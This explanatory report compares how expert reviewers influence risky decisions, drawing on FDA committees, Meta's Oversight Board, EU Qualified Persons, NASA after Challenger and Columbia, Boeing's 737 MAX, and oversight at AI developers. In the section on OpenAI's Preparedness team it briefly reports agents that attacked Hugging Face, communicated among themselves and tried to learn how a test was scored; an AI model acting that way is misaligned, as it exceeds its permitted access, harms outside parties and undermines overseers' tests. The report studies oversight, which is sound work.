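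Many people besides the council were pushing in the same direction, so it is hard to tell how much the council influenced the decision. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes engineers who couldn't reliably filter out illegal sexual scenarios, employees who thought the feature conflicted with OpenAI's mission, and at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. It suggests that the decisive objection may have come from investors, who saw a large risk to the company's reputation and little money to be made. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) notes that the US Federal Trade Commission was also investigating how chatbots affect children.

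The council's advice may have influenced the reasons OpenAI gave. The company said it would first study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, which was the council's main concern. But the evidence that the council changed the decision is weak, because OpenAI kept preparing the launch after the council unanimously objected and shelved it only after other problems had mounted. If the council had held an approval right, it could have blocked the plan in January. Users would have noticed no difference by March, but OpenAI would now need the council's consent to revive the feature.

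OpenAI's web page on the council later listed six members instead of eight, with no reason given. This doesn't show that the other two left because of adult mode.

OpenAI's other council, the planned Frontier Risk Council of cyber defenders, was to deal with more technical dangers and later expand beyond cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), its members would advise on where useful capabilities end and potential misuse begins, and OpenAI would apply what it learned from them to its tests and safeguards. The company promised more details soon, but it doesn't appear to have published a membership list or any record of the council's advice. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the council gave advice or whether OpenAI took it.

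### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, lets one group of outside experts make some decisions and advise on others. Its Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, includes academics, journalists and human-rights specialists. The Board reviews selected decisions to remove a post or leave it up. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains that its rulings on those posts are binding. The Board also recommends changes to Meta's rules and enforcement, but Meta may decline them.

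In 2023, the Oversight Board reviewed a Facebook video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta had left the video up. The Board ordered Meta to remove it and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts. The same experts had made both judgments on the same evidence, but only the order to remove the video was binding.

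The comparison is still imperfect, because suspending a head of government is a bigger step than deleting one video. Meta also accepted the Board's binding power voluntarily, so it had reason to limit that power to decisions it could accept, such as rulings on single posts, which are usually easy to carry out.

Figures for how often Meta follows the Oversight Board's policy advice depend heavily on what counts as compliance. The Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and says Meta has implemented, is implementing, or describes as work it already does 74 per cent of them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives 80 per cent of 326 recommendations, but this includes those for which Meta has promised only to explore feasibility.

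An appendix to Meta's report on the second half of 2025 tracks 89 recommendations. Meta had completed 21 of them (24 per cent), 49 were in progress, 17 were long-term and 2 would receive no further updates. The completion rate probably understates Meta's record, because recommendations that it completed earlier would have dropped off the list.

Some of the completed work is hard to verify. In a case about breast cancer photos that Meta's software had wrongly removed, the Oversight Board recommended that the company regularly audit a sample of automated removals. Meta reported that it had done this or was already doing it, but the Board found in an early report that the company had published nothing to show it. But Meta did start labelling AI-generated content after the Board recommended it, which affected far more people than any ruling on a single post. Advice can matter more than a binding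 decision if it addresses a more important question and the company is willing to follow it.

Neither power stops Meta from rewriting its rules without the Board. In January 2025, the company ended its US fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech, and the Board later criticised it for acting hastily. By the end of that year, Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* had reported that the Board was dissatisfied with parts of its five-year record. The Board has since widened its scope a little. In June 2026, it issued its first ruling on permanent account bans, according to MLex's *Meta's account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026).

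### The Qualified Person in medicines manufacturing

In the European Union, a batch of medicine can't go on sale until a specialist called a Qualified Person has certified it. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, every manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person. They normally need a degree of at least four years in a field such as pharmacy, medicine, chemistry or biology, plus two years' experience testing medicines at an authorised manufacturer. Longer degrees reduce the experience required.

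Suppose a factory makes a batch of 200,000 tablets. Production staff record each step, and the laboratory tests samples for strength and purity. The Qualified Person then checks whether the factory made and tested the batch as the law and the product's licence require, relying partly on colleagues' records and on audits of suppliers. If it did, the Qualified Person certifies the batch in a register that inspectors can examine. If the records show that a machine ran too hot, the Qualified Person can withhold certification until somebody has investigated, and may eventually refuse it. Managers can object, but they can't lawfully sell the batch without certification.

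Signing also carries personal risk. EU countries must enforce Qualified Persons' duties through official measures or a professional code of conduct, and can suspend a person who faces proceedings for neglecting them. In some countries, a serious breach can lead to prosecution. A Qualified Person who gives in to a sales director may therefore lose their career, which makes refusal easier to justify to the boss.

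A Qualified Person's power is strong but narrow. They certify that the factory followed the approved process and that the batch passed the required tests. They can't decide whether a medicine deserves a licence, or block a batch just because another drug would be better for patients. In 2018, regulators discovered that valsartan, a common blood-pressure drug, often contained a probable carcinogen, which they traced to a 2012 change in one supplier's manufacturing process. Qualified Persons had certified affected batches for years because the required tests didn't cover that substance.

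### The Clinical Safety Officer in England

England has a similar role for health software, including AI. Two national standards, in versions dating from 2018, require a Clinical Safety Officer. DCB0129 applies to the company that makes the software, and DCB0160 applies to the hospital or other organisation that puts it into use. Each officer must be an experienced clinician with current professional registration and knowledge of risk management.

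If an English hospital bought the CT tool that looks for bleeding in the brain, its officer would lead a search for ways the tool could harm patients. One entry in the hazard log might describe a bleed that the radiologist finds late because the tool moved the scan down the queue. The team would rate how severe the harm could be and how likely it was, add a safeguard such as a maximum waiting time for every scan, and rate the risk again. The evidence would go into a safety case for the officer to review and approve.

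The officer can refuse to approve an inadequate safety case, and the hospital then can't meet the standard. But the standards make senior management responsible for authorising the software and accepting any remaining risk, so the officer advises on the launch and the managers decide, much as at OpenAI. The officer doesn't have the same statutory responsibility for each release as a Qualified Person, although a clinician who signed a misleading safety case could have to answer to a professional regulator.

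Staff can also bypass the officer. In June 2025, a senior NHS England official warned that AI tools for writing up consultations were widely used even though some didn't meet the required standards. As with a company's AI committee, staff can use a tool without the officer's signature unless somebody, such as the IT department, withholds access until the officer signs.

### Whether binding power changed outcomes

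| Experts | Their power | What their objection blocks | Who can still go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA advisory committee | Advisory | Nothing automatically | The FDA |
| Trial monitoring board | Advisory, with privileged access to results | Nothing automatically | The sponsor or steering committee |
| OpenAI's well-being council | Advisory | Nothing | OpenAI |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Decision right over selected posts, advisory on policy | Meta's decision on the post | Meta, on policy |
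| Qualified Person | Approval right over each batch | Sale of the batch | Nobody without another Qualified Person's certificate |
| Clinical Safety Officer | Approval of the safety case, advisory on launch | Compliance with the standard | Senior management, outside the standard |

The Hun Sen case is the clearest evidence here that binding power changes what an organisation does, because most other things stayed the same, but it is only one case. The effect of the Qualified Person's signature is almost impossible to isolate, because factory inspections, a detailed licence, criminal law and the threat of a recall all apply alongside it. US law gives the power to reject a batch to a company's quality control unit instead of a named individual with set qualifications. Researchers could in principle compare defects under the two systems, but they would have to allow for differences in inspections,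 products and reporting.

Monitoring boards show that an organisation may treat advice as almost binding. Pfizer stopped the torcetrapib trial on its board's advice, although nobody had a veto, because the evidence was strong, the board had set its rules in advance and ignoring a warning about deaths would have been legally dangerous. OpenAI's council had no comparable support. No rule required the company to stop, and the council's objections became public only through a newspaper.

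Publicity led AstraZeneca to correct a number within days, but a nearly unanimous public vote against aducanumab didn't stop the FDA from approving it. Public criticism probably works best when the mistake is easy to explain and correct. It also comes after the fact more often than a veto does, and that delay matters more for a drug or a model that people are already using than for a press release.

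Personal liability can make experts more willing to refuse, even if they only advise, but it can also make them refuse too often. An AI company could measure the value of requiring a domain expert's approval by requiring it for a random half of its new features and only asking for advice on the rest. The override studies lack this comparison, and no AI company is known to have made it.

### The case against giving domain experts a veto

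Expertise in one field isn't enough to settle a decision that involves several. OpenAI's council could judge the danger of emotional dependence, but whether adults should be free to take that risk is partly a question about liberty, on which psychologists have no special authority. The engineers knew more than the council about filtering and age prediction, just as bank validators know more than lending staff about a model's statistics. The valsartan case raises another problem, which is that a signature may reassure people about dangers the signer never checked.

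A veto can also remain in force after new evidence appears. If unfavourable FDA committee votes had been binding, 20 of the 60 new drugs in Daval and colleagues' later count could not have been approved without another vote. Some of those approvals may have been mistakes, but others rested on evidence the committee had never seen. In six other cases, a committee that had voted against a drug supported it at a second meeting. Experts with a veto would therefore need to be available to reconsider, and the organisation would have to wait for them.

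Fluorine-18, a radioactive substance used in certain medical scans, loses half its strength in under two hours, but a standard sterility test takes 14 days. EU manufacturing rules therefore let producers ship such short-lived products before all the results are in, under procedures that the Qualified Person oversees. An AI developer that updates a model every week could similarly let domain experts approve limits on routine changes in advance and ask for a new signature only when a change falls outside them.

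Conflicts of interest affect both advisers and approvers. Pham-Kanter (2014) studied votes on FDA drug committees between 1997 and 2011 and found that members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review had a 63 per cent chance of voting in the company's favour, compared with 52 per cent for members without ties. Members with ties to several companies showed no such bias. Zhang and colleagues found no link between conflicts of interest and disagreement with the FDA, but the conflicts may still have done harm, because the FDA may have agreed with a biased vote. Many Qualified Persons have an even closer tie, because they are employees of the manufacturer whose batches they certify.

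Experts are also not always the more cautious side. In July 2026, an FDA committee supported a melanoma drug that the agency had twice rejected, despite the concerns of the agency's own scientists (Gardner, 2026, *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*). A week earlier, another panel had narrowly recommended letting pharmacies make four peptides popular with wellness influencers, even though there was little evidence that the peptides were safe or effective. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, called the result a victory for the agenda of the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The close vote does not prove that anyone chose the panel to produce that result.

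Whoever appoints the experts can still determine much of the outcome. In June 2025, US Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines and chose replacements, several of whom had criticised vaccines. The theory of advice predicts that an executive who appoints like-minded experts will get frank advice. But those experts will raise few objections, so they won't protect the public from the executive's own bad decisions.

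An approval right makes this temptation stronger, because an organisation can ignore an adviser it dislikes but has to replace an approver. The rules for Qualified Persons limit the damage by setting minimum qualifications that a manufacturer can't waive, but the manufacturer can still choose the most accommodating qualified candidate.

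## Independence of the oversight function and the risk of isolating it

An organisation that picks its own experts can also influence them afterwards, through their pay, their careers and the information they receive. The usual remedy is to make the oversight function independent of the people it checks. But reviewers who work far from a project may hear about problems late or not at all. NASA, the US space agency, has changed its reviewers' place in the organisation several times since 1986, and its record shows the drawbacks of each arrangement.

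### Three kinds of independence

The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) examined who should check software on which a crew's lives depend. It distinguishes three kinds of independence:

- Technical independence: the reviewers took no part in building the system, form their own view of it and preferably use their own test tools.
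- Managerial independence: the reviewers belong to an organisation outside the development programme, and decide for themselves what to test, how to test it and which problems to pursue.
- Financial independence: somebody outside the development programme controls the reviewers' budget.

It helps to ask who hires, pays and can dismiss the reviewers, and who controls what they see. For example, a safety evaluator at an AI developer may have had no part in training the model. But if the head of the model team hired the evaluator and can dismiss them, the evaluator lacks managerial independence. If the team's budget pays for the tests' computing time, the evaluator also lacks financial independence. Even an evaluator who reports to someone outside the team can judge only what the team hands over, which might be an early version of the model without its logs.

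The National Research Council describes four common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Where the reviewers work | Independence | Main advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Outside the developer, reporting to a part of the customer's organisation that isn't running the project | Technical, managerial and financial | Least pressure to approve |
| Modified | At a separate company, but directed and paid by the manager who also directs the developers | Partly technical and managerial | One manager can coordinate both |
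| Internal | At the developer, under different managers | Partly technical and managerial | Staff already know the system |
| Embedded | Beside the developers, under the same managers | Almost none | Fastest feedback |

The US Air Force told the council that the further its reviewers were from the daily work, the later their findings reached the developers. It also believed that developers took more care when capable reviewers were present. These were impressions from experience rather than measurements, but the first describes well the main difficulty of keeping reviewers independent without isolating them.

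A reviewer has to notice a fault and then report it, so the two probabilities multiply. In an invented example, embedded reviewers notice 80 per cent of serious faults but report only half of those, because their managers want to launch. Distant reviewers notice 40 per cent and report 95 per cent of those. The embedded reviewers therefore report 40 per cent of all serious faults and the distant ones 38 per cent, so moving the reviewers away gains nothing. Reviewers who work beside the developers but answer to someone outside the project might notice 75 per cent and report 90 per cent of those, or about 68 per cent of the total. This example shows why much of the argument since Challenger has been about how to keep reviewers close to the work while making their careers independent of the project.

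### Challenger

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared the cold would stop the rubber seals in the boosters' joints from working. NASA managers disputed the advice. Thiokol's managers then discussed it among themselves, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company withdrew its objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

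NASA had its own safety staff, who might have supported the engineers. But the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference that evening, and that none sat on the team making key countdown decisions. The Commission also criticised a management structure in which safety problems could bypass key shuttle managers. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), NASA's chief engineer had overall responsibility for safety but only two employees who worked on safety, reliability and quality. The safety staff were therefore isolated. They also lacked independence, because the programmes they checked funded them.

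The commission recommended a safety office with its own workforce and direct authority throughout NASA. In July 1986, NASA set up a headquarters office that gave safety a senior representative, but NASA did not give the office's head direct authority over safety work across the agency. Safety staff at NASA's space centres still depended on the programmes for money. In 1990, government auditors recommended central funding for safety staff, but NASA did not adopt it.

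### Columbia

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, and a piece of insulating foam from its fuel tank struck the left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. Shuttle managers refused, so the engineers had to show that the crew was in danger without the pictures most likely to show it. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, and its seven crew members died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that safety staff attended the important meetings but were "largely silent". Programmes bought safety services from the space centres, so the shuttle programme decided how much checking it would pay for. One manager at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters on safety, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, two MIT researchers, concluded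 that NASA's system safety programme had kept its name, but most of its important functions had disappeared or passed to contractors.

The safety staff stayed silent partly because of money, but also because they had no means of doing detailed analysis themselves. They could either accept the programme's conclusions or argue in a meeting against people who nearly always knew more. A separate budget would have protected their salaries, but they would still have needed to spend some of it on finding out what foam could do to a wing. The board tested this after the accident by firing foam at a wing panel, which made a large hole in it.

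Information was also lost on its way up. A 40-minute briefing on the damage at one level became a three-minute item at the next. Engineers at two NASA centres expressed their worries in emails that never reached the managers running the mission. Some of those engineers had raised their concerns only through local channels, and changing the safety office's funding would not have fixed that kind of isolation.

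The board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported. The board's models included the Navy's SUBSAFE programme and the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that verifies rockets for the US Air Force. It cited a failure rate of 2.9 per cent for launches that the corporation had checked and 14.6 per cent for commercial ones. The two groups used different rockets and had different customers, so independent checking can't explain the whole difference.

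### NASA's technical authority and its revision

In late 2004, according to Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005), NASA gave its chief engineer, Rex Geveden, the power the board had asked for. Only Geveden could waive a technical requirement, and a shuttle couldn't fly without his signature. His predecessors had mostly just advised. He delegated his authority to 44 experts, each with a warrant for a particular system or subject, and NASA paid them from accounts that project managers did not control. Any employee with a concern was at most two steps from Geveden.

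The experts worked so slowly that people complained in private. In April 2005, about 300 requests for exceptions were still waiting for approval before the first flight after Columbia, far fewer than the 6,000 exceptions associated with Columbia.

*Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) pointed out that the warrant holders, the independent experts who made the decisions, relied on "trusted agents" to gather information for them. These agents were engineers who still worked on the projects and faced the same deadlines as everyone else there, so many of the people informing the warrant holders were not independent.

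Dulac and colleagues also simulated the new authority, using equations based on NASA's plans, accident reports, interviews and their own experience of the agency. They ran the simulation 200 times, varying the settings by up to 30 per cent either way. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time. In the rest, it started well and then collapsed. Overloaded reviewers investigated incidents less thoroughly, which led to poorer repairs, more incidents and a heavier workload. Eventually the reviewers lost so much credibility that extra resources no longer helped, and they granted many exceptions to keep the shuttle flying.

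The three-quarters figure depends on the assumptions and isn't a forecast. The order of events is more useful. In the simulation, a growing backlog of incidents under investigation gave an earlier warning than the number of exceptions, which rose sharply only after the danger had increased. Dulac and colleagues also suggested watching who applied to become a reviewer, since good engineers quickly notice when a post has lost its influence.

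Discovery flew in July 2005 and lost another large piece of foam, which missed the spacecraft. NASA then grounded the fleet for almost a year. An engineer had the power to refuse a launch, but still no one fully understood how the foam behaved.

By 2006, NASA's new administrator, Michael Griffin, was replacing the warrants with a system closer to the projects. Engineers in the agency's existing technical departments and a chief engineer for each project held the authority. They reported through the directors of the space centres to the administrator, while project managers reported through a separate chain. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* list three such authorities, for engineering, safety and health.

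The revision gave authority to people who knew the work and spared them a second network of experts to consult. It also made oversight somewhat less independent. A centre director wants the centre's projects to succeed, so the warrant holders' successors could face pressure from their own managers that the warrant holders had mostly avoided. NASA kept two safeguards against this: it paid technical authorities with money from outside the projects, and it let them reach the administrator without going through project managers. According to NASA (2013), the agency also protected dissenting opinions in response to the Columbia board's findings.

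The new system was tested in June 2006, when the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching Discovery because foam could still come off one part of the tank. Griffin overruled them. They accepted his decision, partly because the crew could take shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Their dissent had reached the person who could act on it, unlike the engineers' emails about Columbia. Discovery returned safely, though one safe flight doesn't show that Griffin was right.

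NASA's technical authorities are still in place, and its *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan* (2018) calls them a key part of the agency's checks and balances. For software on its largest and riskiest projects, NASA goes further and requires reviewers who are technically, managerially and financially independent. If the agency's central review programme can't afford to examine a qualifying project, the project must pay for the review itself or obtain a waiver, according to *SWE-141*, the NASA handbook page on this rule. Financial independence is therefore weakest when money is short, which is also when projects are most tempted to take shortcuts.

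### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted as its representatives. These engineers knew the aircraft and saw the work every day, and the FAA could never have hired enough people to replace them. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit that did this checking, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them. The FAA had previously appointed such engineers individually, but under an authorisation dating from 2009, Boeing chose, paid and managed them.

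In 2020, investigators for the US House of Representatives reported on an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Among respondents who represented the FAA at Boeing, 39 per cent had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey suggests that many of these representatives felt a conflict between their employer's interests and their duty to the regulator, but it doesn't show that pressure led anyone to approve MCAS.

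Information also failed to reach the FAA. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. The House investigators found that some of the representatives knew about this and did not tell the FAA. Key FAA officials also didn't know that Boeing later made MCAS more powerful. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about how MCAS worked. FAA officials were free to object but lacked the information they needed, which was held by people who depended on Boeing.

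In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve each new representative and assign advisers to them, and forbids Boeing to interfere with their work or block their contact with the agency. In February 2024, an expert panel found that Boeing's reorganised unit gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere, but that they could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings that decide who is laid off first. A company can keep using these ordinary management tools after it has formally declared its reviewers independent.

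The FAA also took back some work in 2019, when its own inspectors began issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. In September 2025, it began letting Boeing issue certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks. Alternating keeps FAA inspectors in contact with the factory and should let the agency compare their findings with those of Boeing's staff on similar aircraft.

### A specialist line to the top

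In *Organising for Safety* (2019), Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, argues that specialists in preventing major accidents should work at each site but report to more senior specialists, whose head reports to the chief executive. He intends this to keep them close to the work but protect them from local pressure. In many companies, these specialists instead report to local managers. A refinery's safety engineer, for example, answers to the refinery manager, who decides the engineer's pay and promotion. The engineer has only a looser reporting line (a "dotted line") to an expert at headquarters.

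BP is one of his main examples. Before an explosion killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery in 2005, BP had left safety largely to its local businesses, and specialists at headquarters had little power to make a refinery spend money. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the company created a central safety function with its own staff in the businesses and the authority to intervene.

A plant manager could object that this takes away their control of the safety staff but leaves them responsible for safety. The manager may also start to treat safety as somebody else's job. Hopkins answers that the specialists support and check the line managers, who remain responsible for running the plant safely. His evidence comes mostly from detailed studies of disasters, which explain well how a weak reporting line can silence an expert but don't compare accident rates at companies with the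 two structures.

David Woods, who contributed to the investigation of the Columbia space shuttle accident, argues in *How to design a safety organization* (2012) that a safety organisation must be independent enough to challenge senior managers, involved in everyday decisions, informed about how work is really done, and informative about where the wider organisation should invest. These requirements conflict because a group that challenges managers brings unwelcome news, and managers who feel threatened may keep it away from real decisions and busy with irrelevant statistics.

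Woods calls the typical failure "cold water and an empty gun". The safety group stops work by raising doubts, and then has nothing to offer when the project team asks how to fix the problem within its budget. He would therefore give the group its own money to spend on improvements, and routine duties such as granting exceptions to technical standards. At an AI developer, the safety team might control some computing power and engineers, so that it can build a missing monitor itself instead of only reporting the gap.

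Hopkins and Woods agree that reviewers need protection from the managers they check. But Woods warns that giving a safety group a voice in senior management can leave it disconnected from operations. For example, a chief safety officer who reports to the chief executive but learns about the models only from slides would lack the contact with operations that makes the reporting line useful.

### The three lines model

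Banks and other large companies often divide these duties using the three lines model. In the first line, managers and staff run the business and own its risks. In the second, risk and compliance specialists set standards, and monitor and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which examines whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

Jonas Schuett applied the model to AI developers in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI*. In his version, the research and product teams are the first line. If a team is training an AI system that may help hackers, it runs the tests and fixes what it can. A separate risk function decides what counts as adequate testing and disputes weak results. Internal auditors later check whether anything changed as a result, and tell the board if it didn't. Schuett argues that the model could close gaps in responsibility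 for risks, make risk management more effective and help the board oversee management.

The three lines of defence model has a mixed reputation in banking, the industry that uses it most. In 2013, a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the model had given banks a misplaced sense of security, because it blurred responsibility and risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the staff who generated revenue. In a 2015 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, Arndorfer and Minto identified similar weaknesses, including a second line with too little independence and expertise. They proposed adding external auditors and supervisors as a fourth line. Schuett himself acknowledges that there is little good empirical evidence for the model.

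AI makes the shortage of expertise worse because many of the people who can judge a frontier model's dangers already work on building such models. CSIRO's *Independent Oversight*, guidance from Australia's national science agency, lists the difficulty of finding qualified experts among the drawbacks of independent review boards. The three lines model also does not specify who may refuse or stop anything. A developer can staff all three lines with good people and still let the first line launch a system over the objections of the other two.

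### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, the company described the change as streamlining.

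The two accounts differ less than the headlines suggested. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, notes that nobody disputes that senior staff within existing teams are responsible for separate subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI added that its leaders for these areas and for AI self-improvement report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job.

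If these leaders now work more closely with the people who build the models, they may hear about problems sooner, as NASA's engineers did after 2006. Reporting to a head of safety instead of a product manager also resembles the specialist reporting line that Hopkins recommends. The strength of that line depends on whether Jain sets their pay and priorities, and on whom Jain answers to.

The arrangement could also make it harder to see risks that span several subjects. Constantin argues that no single team now has an overview of them. The Columbia board made a similar criticism of the shuttle programme, where no office was responsible for assessing risk across the whole vehicle. The attack on Hugging Face involved hacking, communication between agents and attempts to learn how a test was scored, so a cybersecurity specialist alone might have understood only part of it. Jain could combine the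 assessments, if that is part of the job and there are staff to do it, but OpenAI's published statement covers only reporting lines and doesn't specify who is responsible for this work.

### Outside evaluators inside AI developers

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to its employees', and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Evaluators who are there all year could read internal discussions, watch training runs and notice if a test was quietly dropped from the schedule, while those who visit shortly before a launch see a nearly finished model and whatever the developer has prepared.

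Rosenbacke and colleagues object that, at most AI developers today, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but "cannot stop anything". Giving outsiders the same access as employees doesn't change this, because most employees can't stop a launch either. They are right about formal authority but understate how much influence access can give, as trial monitoring boards show. Unlike those boards, an evaluator at an AI developer would know at most what the developer knows, and could be bound by a confidentiality agreement.

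The table compares these evaluators with three earlier groups of reviewers.

| Reviewers | Who chooses them | Who pays them | Who can remove them | Who controls their information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle safety staff in 2003 | NASA's space centres | Largely the shuttle programme | The centres | The shuttle programme |
| NASA's warrant holders in 2005 | The chief engineer | A central NASA account | The chief engineer | Partly the projects, through the trusted agents |
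| Boeing's representatives before the 2020 law | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing |
| Evaluators embedded at an AI developer | Their own organisation, with the developer's agreement | Depends on the contract | Their own organisation, or the developer by ending access | The developer |

The last row depends heavily on the contract. If the developer pays the evaluators' organisation and can end the arrangement at short notice, an evaluator who causes trouble may lose their employer its largest client. Money from a fund that several developers pay into, a fixed term and a right to publish when access ends would all reduce this pressure.

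Evaluators may also grow too comfortable with the people around them. US bank supervisors have long kept examiners inside the largest banks. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by finance professor David Beim, found that its supervisors had become too deferential to the banks. One employee said the change was visible within three weeks. The National Research Council had similarly warned that embedded software reviewers may approve a faulty group decision without realising it.

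Outside evaluators could have more influence without a full veto if their objections, like those of internal reviewers, could delay a release until the board replied. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask developers to begin by publishing who holds which powers, and see contracts that give outsiders the power to call a halt as a later step.

### Signs of isolation and remedies

Senior leaders can easily miss that a reviewer is isolated, because an isolated reviewer causes little trouble. A board or an outside auditor could check for the signs below.

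| Sign | What may be happening | Remedy that organisations use or experts propose |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers first see a system after the launch date is set | Changes are already too expensive | NASA brings in software reviewers no later than the review of the system's requirements |
| Findings go unanswered | Nobody has to act on them | Reviewers send findings to developers and senior managers at the same time |
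| Reviewers never meet operators | They know the test results but not the daily faults | The Navy's nuclear propulsion programme rotates headquarters staff through field posts |
| Reviewers see only summaries | The project chooses the evidence | Reviewers get direct access to logs and use their own tools |
| Unfinished investigations pile up | Reviewers are overloaded | More reviewers share the decisions |
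| Good engineers avoid the job | The post has lost its influence | NASA planned to pay its senior technical experts on a par with executives |

No single sign is conclusive. An unanswered finding may have been trivial, and a team can answer every finding without changing anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues, like the bank regulators, therefore look for decisions that changed after a challenge.

Rotation gives reviewers recent experience of the work, but it can weaken their independence. An AI safety reviewer who expects to return to the model team next year may avoid upsetting its leader. The Navy's nuclear programme rotates key staff but gives its director a minimum term of eight years, so that the director can resist short-term pressure. An AI developer could let reviewers spend time with operators or on other products, but keep them off the team whose model they will judge next.

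Joint reviews bring reviewers, developers and operators together, which helps when each group knows something the others don't. They also expose the reviewers to group pressure. During the Columbia mission, people in the management meetings felt they should stay quiet unless the subject was their own speciality. Asking reviewers to write down their conclusions before the meeting would preserve an independent view, and leaders can ask for objections when they hear none. In the Navy's nuclear programme, managers have to examine a proposal critically themselves if nobody offers a minority opinion.

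Sharing data is probably the easiest remedy, but it works only if the data include the right events. NASA's main database of shuttle problems recorded a foam strike only if managers had officially declared it an anomaly. Even a reviewer with full access to the database would not have seen how often foam was hitting the spacecraft, and would have underestimated the danger. An AI developer could make the same mistake by giving reviewers its confirmed incidents but not the alerts that on-call staff dismissed. A list of confirmed incidents might have left out OpenAI's alert of 27 June, which was probably the most important warning before the Hugging Face breach.

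## Accountability and the match between responsibility and authority

When an organisation dismisses a warning sign and harm follows, someone has to answer for the decision. This can go wrong if people blame somebody who could not have prevented the harm, or if the person who made the decision never has to explain it. For example, blaming OpenAI's on-call staff for their advice of 27 June would be fair only if they had the authority to halt the test, and OpenAI has not made clear whether they did.

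### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of an automated system can end up protecting the technology's reputation in a similar way, by being blamed for a failure over which they had little control.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it. News reports concentrated on this mistake and gave less space to the fact that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. The two junior pilots had also spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, so they had little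 practice flying by hand. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight, however much of it the computer controls.

After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, people again blamed the pilots until the role of MCAS became clear, as Johann Laux, a researcher on the law of human oversight, pointed out on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast.

Operators sometimes escape blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians couldn't see the fault, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents in which an operator was visibly in a position to act.

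### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to watch the system and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents but does not assign legal blame, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

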